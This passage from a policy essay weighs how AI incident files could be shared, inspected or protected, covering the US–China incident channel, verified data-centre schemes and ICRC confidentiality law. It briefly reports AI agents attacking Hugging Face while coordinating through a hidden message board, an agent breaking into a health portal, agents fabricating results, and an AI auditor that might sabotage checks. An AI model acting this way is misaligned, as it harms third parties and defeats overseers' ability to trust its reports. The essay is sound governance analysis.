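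Developers would also have to let the two governments interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and some would have American and Chinese auditors working inside the organisation. Reports on these checks would go to the Executive Council and leave out as much sensitive material as possible. For an American developer, the obvious problem is that a Chinese inspector would remember what she read even if she couldn't carry out a hard drive.

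The authors accept this drawback, listing leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan, along with the loss of America's technological lead. Leaks would also be less harmful under the plan than they would be today. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when they wrote, took around 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and a new run of that size would be illegal. Permitted runs could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors would see fairly ordinary work.

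If the labs were still racing, the same rules would give each power details of its rival's newest methods, and it seems unlikely that either would agree. The draft's information rules for a halt therefore can't simply be applied to incident files from today's labs. Even during a halt, the authors expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their own data centres, and would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive ones.

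### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

The two governments could instead keep their own files and warn each other when something goes wrong, which is roughly what they have agreed to do. After a summit at the White House on 25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the official wordings, in which the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it "AI". Three days later, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade news report, reported that the channel had no starting date. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

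In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to mention. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is likely to trigger the channel's use, and that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

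Under this arrangement the files stay where they are. Each government collects reports from its own companies, decides what the other needs to know and sends a message. The sender can leave out anything, and the receiver cannot check the message against the logs. This avoids having to trust an outside holder, but only because neither side has to hand over much.

Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. A day later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted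 that there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. The next day, Bessent praised the resulting agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement may matter a great deal, but it doesn't require either side to disclose anything.

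The channel is decent evidence that both powers prefer to deal with each other directly. It's weaker evidence that they would reject a custodian, since nobody seems to have offered them one. They also agreed to warn each other despite their intense rivalry, so suspicion doesn't rule out every exchange. But Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, as VOA reported. If he is right, a shared archive of test results is a long way off.

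### A doubt from Moscow

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks even an inspectorate is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), he argued that an IAEA for AI would need to verify what countries were doing, and that this is practically impossible. Advanced work may be secret, and the technology has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly, and can be built into a huge number of systems. He also considers the Pentagon's attitude important, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

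Scher and colleagues would answer that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that very large data centres are hard to hide, though they concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Kozyulin seems to me too pessimistic about large training runs and about right on software already in circulation. His objection is to inspection, however, and a custodian that only stores what developers choose to deposit doesn't have to verify anything. His point about secrecy, made in a short comment to a news site rather than a study, still helps the great-power case, because each government will go on trusting its own spies if nobody can check an outside body's information.

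### Two holders are still very few

Joint control fixes one problem with leaving the files to a single government, because the two rivals would watch each other. If the United States wanted to play down an accident at a favoured company, Chinese officials with the same file would have good reason to object.

The United States and China would have much less reason to protect other countries. Suppose an American agent discovers an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals in Kenya and Brazil use. Under joint control, both powers might learn of it before the hospitals did, and both have intelligence services that could use it. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal there. Australia is not part of the US–China channel, and a two-power council would probably need both members' consent to share the file with it, so either could refuse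 for reasons unrelated to Australia.

Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that their agreement would enable authoritarian rule. They argue that the current path is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would limit abuse. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers the race, but it is much less persuasive to someone who prefers the fifteen-member council in the other draft, which would also stop the race and would give two governments far less information about everyone else's work.

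A holder with two members is also fragile. The trade truce between the United States and China runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times, and China has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip limits. If the two countries fell out, a council that needs consensus could not make new decisions, and each government would keep the information it had already received. A wider body could continue with its remaining members.

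Two-power control also does nothing to encourage candour, which was the best reason to want a custodian. An engineer who leaves a worry out of her notes because Alabama might subpoena them is unlikely to include it if people in Washington and Beijing will read them.

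## The case for inspecting the information without moving it

An archive in Geneva or a council run by the United States and China would hold copies of files that governments want, so either would need legal protection, physical security and staff whom rival states could trust. A third group of proposals avoids most of these requirements by leaving the files with the developer. Inspectors would read them on the developer's premises, or a jointly guarded computer facility would run agreed tests on them. The international body would keep only its findings, its seals on the equipment and a log of who had looked at what.

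The main advantage is that nobody can get the developer's files from the body, because it doesn't have them. A court that ordered it to produce an incident file would get a few pages of conclusions. A spy on its staff could pass on what she remembered but couldn't copy 70,000 messages. Inspection also remains possible when a developer is under an order to preserve its documents.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate possible AI agreements by how well states could check each other's compliance. They think states could already check an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks. The main obstacle is worry about what the receiving state will do with the knowledge, and they expect that to remain true even after years of work on better tools. A state that receives only the answer to a question, and not the underlying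 information, has much less to misuse.

The developer's own government can still demand the originals. This approach therefore would not protect them from Alabama's subpoena, but Washington might accept it for the same reason.

### Reading on the premises

On-site reading needs the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of ways to check AI hardware, rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspecting documents should be easier than inspecting chips. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments see their source code in tightly controlled premises.

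The three outside investigators visited OpenAI under a similar arrangement, except that OpenAI set the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes terms that an evaluator and a developer could agree in advance. The evaluator might work under escort on company-managed devices and see only what the task requires, while the company logs the activity. The terms would also let the evaluator request more access after an unexpected finding. Strict rules make a developer more willing to open its systems, but they can also prevent a thorough evaluation.

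Someone has to decide what happens when a developer refuses an inspector's request. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes an arbitration authority to decide whether the company must comply or whether a substitute it has offered is good enough. If information is still missing because it doesn't exist or the company won't release it, the inspecting organisation should say so in its report. The power to publish a refusal matters a great deal for a body without an archive.

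Scher and colleagues propose a harsher remedy in their draft agreement on superintelligence. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that a data centre's chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. This might work for a suspected illegal training run, but it would be absurd in a dispute over a memo.

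Inspectors would still remember what they read, as they would under a two-power council. For very sensitive material, Harack and colleagues suggest barring inspectors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, inspectors might live and work for years in a place cut off from outside communications, but Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases. Alternatively, machines could do most of the reading.

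### The mutually verified data centre

The Oxford scheme is meant to show whether a state's AI computing follows agreed rules without revealing the state's models and data to the verifier. The verifier's tests must also stay secret, because a state that knew them could prepare for them.

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the first side's data centre and confirm what hardware is in it. They install sensors that can detect tampering but can't detect what the chips are computing.
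2. Verification hardware in the network records the data that passes through. The owner keeps the full record, and the checking side gets only cryptographic commitments. These are short strings calculated from the data, which work like fingerprints: they don't reveal the content, but they can later prove that a file is the original one.
3. The owner sends the data, encrypted, to a second data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. The checking side sends its tests there too.
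4. Computers in the second data centre compare the data with the commitments and then run the tests. Both sides can review the code beforehand, though each can keep sensitive parts of its material hidden from the other.
5. Both sides learn the results, and the facility deletes the sensitive data in a way that they can verify.

The information does move to the second data centre, which acts as its custodian only while the tests run. Nothing should enter or leave that data centre without the consent of both sides. In a stricter version, each side adds its own encryption to new data as it leaves the first data centre, so even the owner can't use a newly trained model until the checking side releases its key. A developer whose expensive model was locked this way would have a strong reason to answer the checking side's questions.

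A human assessor could still work inside the facility, examining whatever the inspected side agreed to show and sending out one yes or no for each judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest signalling the answer with a flag visible from far outside the building.

Parts of the scheme already exist. Some AI chips have security features, known as confidential computing, that let two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. These features could replace the network recorders in the second step. UK AISI has used them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a simpler way to do the recording, using a gateway device on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would examine one device instead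 of every server. The design is only schematic, and it does not address computers that the owner never declared.

### Where it could stand

A third country or an international institution could control the second data centre. Harack and colleagues favour a host that isn't closely aligned with either side, but they take no position on whether an international institution is needed. The parties could guard the building themselves, as states guard their embassies. The host could still seize it by force, monitor its signals, and control which people and equipment reach it. Having several facilities in different countries would at least keep any one host from winning concessions by threatening closure.

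The report suggests that, because of the risk of seizure, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data. This is sensible for a place that checks files and then deletes them, but it would ruin an archive. If the United States and China could each erase the records, they would be most likely to do so during a crisis, when other countries would need them most. One building could hardly serve both purposes under the same terms.

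According to the report, construction could start immediately, and a working system might be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The main technical obstacle is security. When Harack and colleagues wrote, no civilian AI data centre was known to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A small facility without an internet connection would be easier to defend, though both sides would still have to monitor it somehow. The report describes the feasibility of building such a facility as a major crux for the whole field.

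### How much may leave

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people. They want developers to declare their models, data and code only through technology that keeps them confidential. They worry less about declarations of who owns large computing clusters, because those declarations would be less directly useful to a rival.

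One way to meet this standard is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that can take in a lot of information but let very little out. The checking side supplies and operates the computers. The inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, watches the screens and makes sure nobody walks out with a storage device. A bribed guard could defeat this, but developers already run that risk in their own data centres. The cluster doesn't have to be in a neutral country, because the inspected side controls what leaves the room.

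Both teams draw on a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, which focuses more on containing the model. Baker and colleagues cite it for the idea that copies of a model could stay encrypted so that only approved chips could open them, and that every use could be known. Harack and colleagues cite its calculations that a model needs very little outside bandwidth to answer users. A data centre could therefore work with a low-bandwidth connection. These measures protect a model from thieves in general, while the trusted cluster mainly protects it from the people checking it.

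| | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Baker and colleagues: trusted cluster | Harack and colleagues: neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the checking happens | Inside the company, possibly on its devices | In a room that the inspected side guards, on the checking side's computers | In a jointly guarded building, preferably in a neutral country |
| Who controls what leaves | The company, under a contract | The inspected side | Both sides |
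| What the checking side learns | What the evaluator is allowed to see | Pass or fail, or slightly more if auditors need it | Test results, or one yes or no per human judgment |
| Where the full record remains | With the company | With the inspected side | With the inspected side |

### Questions that nobody has written yet

A yes-or-no answer is enough to show whether a training run stayed under a limit, but incident investigators often don't know in advance what to ask. Anyone writing a test before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would have had to anticipate that agents might coordinate through an improvised message board. Investigators can find such things if they can read freely, follow leads and change their questions, but this reveals more information.

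Baker and colleagues recognise that fixed tests need a lot of foresight and that human auditors who work step by step see intermediate results. AI auditors could follow leads and then have their memories wiped, but in 2025 it was unclear when they would be capable and reliable enough. They are much more capable now, but their reliability is harder to vouch for because METR has recorded agents fabricating results.

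*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an AI reviewer that would screen a developer's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what is relevant to compliance. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that the review happened every time it should have. They would also need to know that the reviewer wasn't sabotaging the check.

Narrow answers can also reveal more than they seem to. Harack and colleagues give the example of comparing one state's declared electricity grid with another's estimates, where a cleverly designed query could reveal the location of major power users. Someone would have to approve each question and keep track of what the answers reveal in combination.

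The Oxford scheme also can't, by itself, verify computing that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the AI could move data in and out through them. The Hugging Face attack was such a case, so the scheme would suit many routine capability tests better than the worst incidents.

### When the developer's record is the only one

A body that keeps only its findings relies on the developer to preserve the underlying logs. Once the verification hardware has recorded a commitment to a log, the body can detect that the log is missing or has been altered, but it can't recover the original from the commitment. A log that was false from the start will still match its commitment, so this check won't detect it.

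Staff memos might never pass through the verification hardware. Harack and colleagues consider giving the verifier controlled access to a developer's internal systems, including incident-reporting systems. But the developer could keep a second, secret system, and it is very hard to prove that none exists.

Short storage periods are another weakness. Baker and colleagues would leave training data and users' prompts with the party that must prove its compliance. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping this data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially when nothing looks wrong. At OpenAI, an internal team had noticed the agents' message board a month before the alert of 27 June. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after a week, nobody could have gone back to see how the behaviour began.

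An outside evaluator who works only on company devices has a similar problem, because her notes stay with the company she is assessing. If the company ends her access, she may have only her memory and whatever report it let her take. An international body could insist on keeping its own notes, but it would then have to protect them.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a building near the developer's offices, secured by the checking side, where employees could talk to inspectors. The developer would have to send relevant staff there regularly, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as a whistleblower, and every visit could last the same amount of time. An employee could look at the declarations about her own work and say whether they were true. She could tell the inspectors only a small, agreed amount of information and couldn't bring the company's data or code.

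A whistleblower's statement might not exist anywhere else, so the inspectors would have to write it down or rely on memory. If they wrote it down, the body would hold a small archive of names and accusations, which a prosecutor or an angry employer might want more than any log. Those notes would need the protection from courts and searches that inspecting information in place was supposed to make unnecessary. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as one incentive for whistleblowers.

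## Do courts respect a right to stay silent? The Red Cross precedent

An inspectorate that leaves the files with the developer will still have its own notes, and a court will eventually want them. The ICRC has had this problem for decades. Its staff visit prisons and war zones, interview detainees in private and report what they find to the authorities in charge. Lawyers want this material because it may be the best record of what happened. International criminal courts have accepted the ICRC's right to refuse to disclose it, but in 2013 an American military judge rejected its claim that the right is absolute.

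### What the silence is for

The ICRC wants to stop abuse while it is happening. A delegate who learns that guards are beating prisoners tells the guards' superiors, asks them to investigate, and normally tells nobody else. Governments and armed groups let her in partly because they don't expect to face her in court later. In its memorandum of April 2015, the ICRC says its staff move around war zones without armed protection, so their safety depends on the fighters' trust. It also fears that it would lose its reputation for neutrality if it helped one side in a trial.

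The government that runs a prison therefore sees what the ICRC reports about it. An AI body built on this model would report the problems it found to the developer, and perhaps to the developer's home government, but to no one else. It would be more like an inspectorate than an archive that hides files from governments. The ICRC leaves punishment to others and describes its method as complementary to prosecution, so prosecutors have to build their cases from other evidence.

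### The witness in the Simić case

In February 1999 a prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked whether a former ICRC employee could give evidence against five men accused of crimes in the Bosnian war. The witness was willing to testify about what he had learned through his work for the ICRC, but the ICRC objected.

The prosecutor accepted that governments might shut out ICRC staff who could later testify. But he argued that the ICRC had no legal right to silence a willing former employee, and that the judges should decide case by case, protecting the ICRC's interests with special measures for the witness and excluding him only in exceptional circumstances. The extracts in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* also show that the ICRC was prepared to let the judges admit such evidence, but only if the crimes were of the utmost gravity, the case could not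 go ahead without the evidence, and admitting it would not harm the ICRC's work. Since the ICRC believed that testimony always harmed its work, the last condition would have given it nearly everything it wanted.

On 27 July 1999 the judges refused to hear the witness, two of the three because they held that the ICRC's right to stay silent was absolute. These two first reasoned that what an employee learns on official duty, unlike what he learns in private life, belongs to the ICRC, which can object to its disclosure. They then found nothing in the tribunal's own rules that settled the matter, so they turned to customary international law. A customary rule binds states without a treaty if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it.

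The two judges derived the rule from the Geneva Conventions. They reasoned that states, having given the ICRC its tasks in the Conventions, must have meant it to have the means to carry them out. The ICRC needs the trust of prison authorities to visit prisons, and it would lose that trust if its staff testified. States that joined the Conventions had therefore accepted a duty to keep ICRC information out of court. Since 188 states had joined, the judges also treated the duty as customary law. They also relied on the ICRC's consistent refusal to let staff testify since the Second World War, its headquarters agreements, and the UN General Assembly's unanimous decision to give it observer status.

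The prosecutor pointed out that the ICRC sometimes condemns violations in public. The judges answered that these statements never accuse particular people, and took them as evidence of the ICRC's neutrality. Because they had found an absolute rule, they saw no reason to weigh the ICRC's interest against the needs of the trial or to consider protective measures (ICTY, *Decision on the Prosecution Motion under Rule 73*, 1999).

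The judges' argument is weak where it infers that states accepted an absolute right to silence by joining a treaty. A government could ratify the Conventions, and value the ICRC's prison visits, without ever having thought about whether a former employee might testify at a war crimes trial. The judges showed that confidentiality is useful to the ICRC, and probably that it is necessary, but not that states agreed to it however much it might harm a trial.

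Judge David Hunt made roughly this objection in a separate opinion. He noted that many states had exempted ICRC staff from testifying in their national courts but had done nothing comparable for international criminal courts, which hardly existed when they drafted the Conventions. He would have weighed the ICRC's interest against the importance of the evidence in each case. In this case he thought the ICRC's interest clearly outweighed the evidence's importance, so he agreed with the result.

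Hunt gave two examples of when a court might need to make the final decision on disclosure. ICRC evidence might be vital to prove an accused person innocent, or to convict someone in a trial of overwhelming importance. The first would easily arise with AI. Suppose prosecutors charge an engineer with sabotaging a hospital's computers, and a custodian holds a log showing that an AI agent did it. Under the majority's rule, she could go to prison while the custodian kept silent. Any treaty for an AI custodian would need to address this problem, and an absolute right to stay silent is hard to defend.

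### What states wrote into Rule 73

States included the ICRC's privilege in Rule 73 of the International Criminal Court's (ICC) procedural rules, which is unrelated to the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 73. The ICC rule makes whatever the ICRC learns in the course of its work privileged, so present and former staff can't be made to disclose it in testimony. The court can use the information if the ICRC has already made it public, waives the privilege, or, after consultation, does not object in writing.

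The consultation begins when the court decides that ICRC information is "of great importance for a particular case". The two sides then look for a solution together, considering how relevant the evidence is, whether anyone else could supply it, the interests of justice and of victims, and the work of both institutions. Rule 73 does not specify what happens if they fail to agree. The most natural reading is that a written objection from the ICRC is final, because the privilege lapses only when the ICRC gives way. The judge at Guantanamo nevertheless thought the rule seemed to permit a balancing of interests.

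Rule 73 is much better evidence of what states want than *Simić*, because states wrote it. According to the ICRC, more than 100 states took part in the negotiations, and no other organisation, governmental or private, received this privilege. Writing the rule also let states control its details. A custodian whose founders persuaded states to write a similar rule would not have to wait decades for a custom to form, but the rule would protect it only before the court whose rules contained it.

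The body that took over the remaining work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals later adopted a rule, Rule 10, that also protects information a third party has received from the ICRC in confidence. For AI, this could matter more than protecting the custodian's own archive, because a custodian that warned Barbados about a rogue agent would lose control of the warning once a ministry there had a copy.

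The Rwanda tribunal applied the privilege narrowly. In three cases between 2004 and 2011, it considered a witness who had worked for either the ICRC or the Belgian Red Cross. In the first, neither organisation objected to his testimony, so the judges left the legal questions open. In the second and third, they found that he had not been an ICRC employee, so the privilege did not apply. The judges in the second case stressed that the right comes from the ICRC's unique role in the Geneva Conventions, and repeated a remark from *Simić* that recognising it "does not open the floodgates" to other organisations. If a national Red Cross society can't claim the privilege, a new foundation for AI incident files has little chance of doing so.

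### The reports at Guantanamo

National courts are the harder test, because Alabama or an injured company would go to them. The best-documented American dispute began when lawyers for the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks asked to inspect the conditions in which their clients were held at Guantanamo Bay. The US government replied that the ICRC already visited regularly. The lawyers then asked for everything the ICRC and the Defense Department had written to each other about those conditions, hoping to find arguments against the death penalty.

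The government's first reply made the request almost inevitable. An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling a court that an international body inspects it and then objecting when the other side asks to see the findings. If a custodian's reports are to stay secret, its rules should forbid depositors from citing its inspections as a defence.

Lawyers for Omar Khadr, another Guantanamo prisoner, had already made a similar request in the *Defense Motion To Compel Production of Documents* (2008), which sought the ICRC's correspondence with the US government about the American detention centre at Bagram in Afghanistan.

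The ICRC intervened to stop disclosure. Its *Motion of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2013) argued that *Simić* and the later cases had established a customary rule, that American courts treat customary international law as part of their own law, and that judges should read statutes so as to avoid breaking it. The motion also quoted a Defense Department lawyer's 2005 declaration that confidentiality was critical to the ICRC's work, made when the government was resisting a Freedom of Information Act request for the same kind of reports. The government won that case under a statutory exemption for sensitive information from international organisations, so American law kept the reports from the public without recognising any right to keep them from a defendant.

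The chief prosecutor, Brigadier General Mark Martins, took a middle position. According to Lawfare, he doubted that American law had absorbed all of customary international law, but agreed that disclosure would seriously harm the ICRC's mission. The Defense Department had refused to show the reports even to the prosecutors.

Judge James Pohl ruled on 6 November 2013 that the ICRC had no absolute privilege under American law. Congress and President Reagan had given the organisation special status, but neither had specifically protected its work from disclosure. Pohl knew of no national court that had recognised the privilege, and he considered the international decisions inconsistent. Dvaladze reproduces the main passages of the ruling in *United States of America, Military Commissions Trial Judiciary, Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*.

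He then looked at a test by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, which American judges often use to decide whether a confidential relationship deserves a privilege. The test has four conditions.

1. The people involved communicated in the belief that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. Their relationship could not work properly without confidentiality.
3. The community wants to encourage relationships of this kind.
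4. Disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help the court reach a correct result.

Pohl thought the ICRC clearly met the first three. On the fourth, he noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal's defendants had faced prison, while these men faced execution. He ordered the government to deliver all the correspondence to the court without letting the prosecutors read it, so that he could decide under seal what the defence needed. The ICRC said publicly that it was "disappointed" (Just Security, *ICRC's Public Reply Regarding Order to Turn Over Confidential Reports*).

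The ruling has two weaknesses. Pohl relied on Hunt's opinion for the idea of balancing, but Hunt's doubts concerned international criminal courts. Hunt had allowed that the ICRC's agreements with states might well support an absolute rule in national courts, such as Pohl's. Steven Ratner, a law professor who once worked in the ICRC's legal division, pointed out in Just Security's *Should ICRC Reports on Detainee Visits be Turned Over* (2013) that Pohl had considered what the defendants might lose without the reports, but not what prisoners elsewhere might lose if governments responded to disclosure by refusing the ICRC access.

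Ratner still thought the customary-law claim was a close call, for much the same reason as Hunt. He wanted the judge to consult the ICRC, as Rule 73 provides. He also noted that the ICRC must have known for years that defendants might seek its Guantanamo reports, yet it kept visiting and governments kept letting it in. No court had yet ordered disclosure, so this doesn't refute the claim that disclosure would close prisons to the ICRC, but it makes the size of the danger very hard to judge.

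In a later ruling in the same case, the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *AE 617K Ruling* (2019), Judge Keith Parrella did not need to decide on privilege. One defendant had asked for whatever the ICRC told the US government between 1996 and 2002 about whether an armed conflict with al-Qaeda existed. Parrella refused because the ICRC's opinion was not evidence of the underlying facts. A court might refuse a request for an AI custodian's analyses for the same reason, since it may have little use for a custodian's opinion of an incident when it can demand the developer's logs.

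All these disputes concerned copies held by the government, not the ICRC's archive in Geneva or the immunity of its staff. Ratner pointed out that the ICRC's brief did not rely on any agreement in which the United States had promised to keep the reports out of court, and thought such a promise would have made its case much stronger. The ICRC's recent agreements include a clause making that promise, which would be just as valuable to an AI custodian.

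### Canada's two routes

A Canadian judge could reach either result. Canadian courts also use Wigmore's four conditions for confidential relationships that have no fixed privilege, and the Supreme Court of Canada applied them to a journalist's source in *R. v. National Post* (2010). Under that test, the ICRC would have to show in each case that the balance favours confidentiality, as Judge Hunt would have required.

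The ICRC would do better to argue from customary international law. In *R. v. Hape* (2007) and *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), neither of which involved the ICRC, the Supreme Court of Canada treated customary international law as part of Canadian common law unless legislation conflicts with it. If *Simić* describes custom correctly, a Canadian court would have no competing interests to balance. The argument therefore depends on whether states accepted an absolute right when they ratified the Geneva Conventions, and a judge who shares Hunt's or Ratner's doubts would probably apply the Wigmore test instead.

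An AI custodian without a treaty could use only the first route, because customary international law does not protect it. In both Canada and the United States, it would not know whether its promise of confidentiality would hold until someone had sued.

### Who can break the silence

The privilege belongs to the ICRC, so the person who confided in it can't insist on silence. Under the ICRC memorandum, its most senior officials may waive the privilege in writing if they think silence would impede justice and speaking would not harm its work. They count any damage to its access, safety or neutral reputation as harm, so waivers should be rare. The organisation also has a policy on when to speak in public, which matters to it partly because it was condemned for saying so little during the Holocaust.

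This discretion would worry an engineer who had told an AI custodian that her manager ignored a warning, because she would have to trust its future directors as well as its current ones. Requiring her consent before disclosure would reassure her, but it would also stop the custodian from releasing her statement when lives depended on it, unless the treaty made an exception. Any such exception would give her a reason to leave something out.

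No legal privilege can prevent leaks. In April 2009 the journalist Mark Danner obtained a 2007 ICRC report on the CIA's torture of al-Qaeda suspects. Ratner thought an ICRC colleague might be pleased, since the report was thorough and exposed grave abuses. The colleague was furious, because governments might now fear that a disgruntled official would pass their own reports to the press. The ICRC had also warned, in a letter reproduced in The Torture Database, that it could lose access to prisoners if its detention reports were published.

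Ratner believes the leak helped to end the worst practices, such as waterboarding. The ICRC's confidentiality can therefore mean that the public learns of abuse late or never. Legal privilege also doesn't prevent theft, and in 2022 hackers broke into servers that held ICRC data. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, courts must still refuse a leaked document as evidence. That helps in a trial, but it doesn't contain a software flaw once the details are on the internet.

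### A weaker right for war correspondents

Journalists have a more limited protection that an AI body might find easier to get. Jonathan Randal of the *Washington Post* interviewed Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, during the war. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal wanted Randal to testify about the interview, and the trial judges subpoenaed him. The Appeals Chamber set the subpoena aside in December 2002. It accepted that reporters who regularly became witnesses would find fewer people willing to talk to them and might become targets.

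But the judges kept the final decision for the court. A court may compel a war correspondent to testify if the evidence has direct and important value for a core issue in the case and the court cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. The same judges mentioned the ICRC's right to withhold information as already established. The ICRC presents this as confirmation of *Simić*, while Pohl saw only a passing reference. Pohl's reading is more accurate, since nobody in the *Randal* case was asking for ICRC evidence.

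| | Who has the last word | What can overcome the silence |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC in *Simić* | The ICRC | Only its consent |
| ICRC under the ICC's Rule 73 | The ICRC, on the most natural reading | Its consent, or its own earlier publication |
| War correspondents in *Randal* | The court | Important evidence on a core issue that the court can't reasonably get elsewhere |
| ICRC at Guantanamo, 2013 | The military judge | Relevance and necessity, which the judge assesses under seal |

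War correspondents have no treaty mandate and no agreement with any host state. Their protection from having to testify rests on the public's need for information from war zones, which would be harder to get if they testified. An AI body could make a similar argument about information from inside laboratories.

### What an AI body could claim

The ICRC's privilege rests on several things at once, and a new body would start with few of them.

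| What supports the ICRC's privilege | Could an AI body claim it? |
|---|---|
| Tasks set out in the Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified | Only after states agreed on a treaty, and it would need the United States and China most |
| A refusal to testify that goes back to the Second World War | No |
| Access that depends on the trust of the people it visits | Partly: for voluntary deposits and staff statements, but much less for inspections that the law requires |
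| Neutrality between opponents | With difficulty, if governments ran it or developers paid for it |
| No part in punishing anyone | Only if it neither enforced rules nor published reports to assign blame |
| Staff who promise lasting confidentiality | Yes, from the first day |

The treaty mandate matters most, because the judges in *Simić* derived everything else from it. Long practice matters less than it seems. It helped to prove a custom, but states created the privilege in Rule 73 by writing it down, and they could do the same for a new body.

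The comparison between the ICRC and a custodian of AI safety information is weakest on the need for access. No court can force a militia to open its prison, so if the ICRC lost the militia's trust, it would be shut out and the prisoners would suffer. But a government can order a developer within its borders to admit inspectors and punish it for refusing. The argument from trust is therefore persuasive only for information that an order can't obtain, such as an engineer's private doubts or a near miss that left no trace.

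The design of several current proposals would also rule out the ICRC's argument. The scientists' registry would eventually publish its records, and Scher and colleagues' technical body could have chips switched off. Either might deserve the immunity from search that inspectors have under other treaties, but neither could argue that it must stay silent because it never takes sides.

Under Wigmore's conditions, a new body would have somewhat better odds in an ordinary lawsuit. A deposit agreement would meet the first condition, and a judge might well accept the third. The second is doubtful, since developers already have legal reasons to investigate their own accidents. The fourth depends on the case. The stakes in Alabama's consumer protection claim against OpenAI are far lower than a death sentence, so a judge might protect a custodian's notes in that case but order their release in one where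 an AI system had killed people. An engineer deciding what to write down can't know which kind of case will arise.

The *Randal* test would protect an incident log well, because a court can usually get the original from the developer. A whistleblower's statement would get the least protection, because the custodian may hold the only copy. If states want employees to speak candidly, they will have to give those statements protection closer to that of Rule 73 and decide in advance whether an innocent defendant may see them.

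## Do host states protect what they host?

A right to stay silent helps a custodian in court, but the police can also come to its premises with a warrant. Supporters of a neutral seat expect the host country to keep them out. In the clearest European case of a state breaking this kind of promise, the judges ruled firmly against the state. The ruling took nearly four and a half years, and the police had read the files long before then.

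### What the host promises

A headquarters agreement mostly obliges the host state not to interfere with the organisation. The European Union's institutions have this protection in every member state under a protocol whose terms are typical. No authority may search the EU's buildings or confiscate anything in them, and the archives are inviolable. National authorities need permission from the EU's Court of Justice before they take legal measures against EU property. The EU and national authorities must cooperate in applying the protocol.

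The host's own police, prosecutors and judges have to keep this promise, often in a hurry and perhaps without having heard of it. If they get it wrong, the organisation needs a higher authority to complain to. The EU has a court whose rulings bind its members. Headquarters agreements typically provide for arbitration instead, and the host then has to honour the award.

### A search in Ljubljana

In 2015 Slovenian authorities were investigating the 2013 restructuring of a commercial bank and suspected the governor of the central bank and some of his staff of abuse of power. The central bank sent them some documents, but they thought it was withholding others. On 6 July 2016 they searched the central bank's building under orders from a Ljubljana court. They took every message in the governor's email account, all the files and papers from 2012 to 2014 on his computers and in his office, and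 the files on the central bank's server that related to him.

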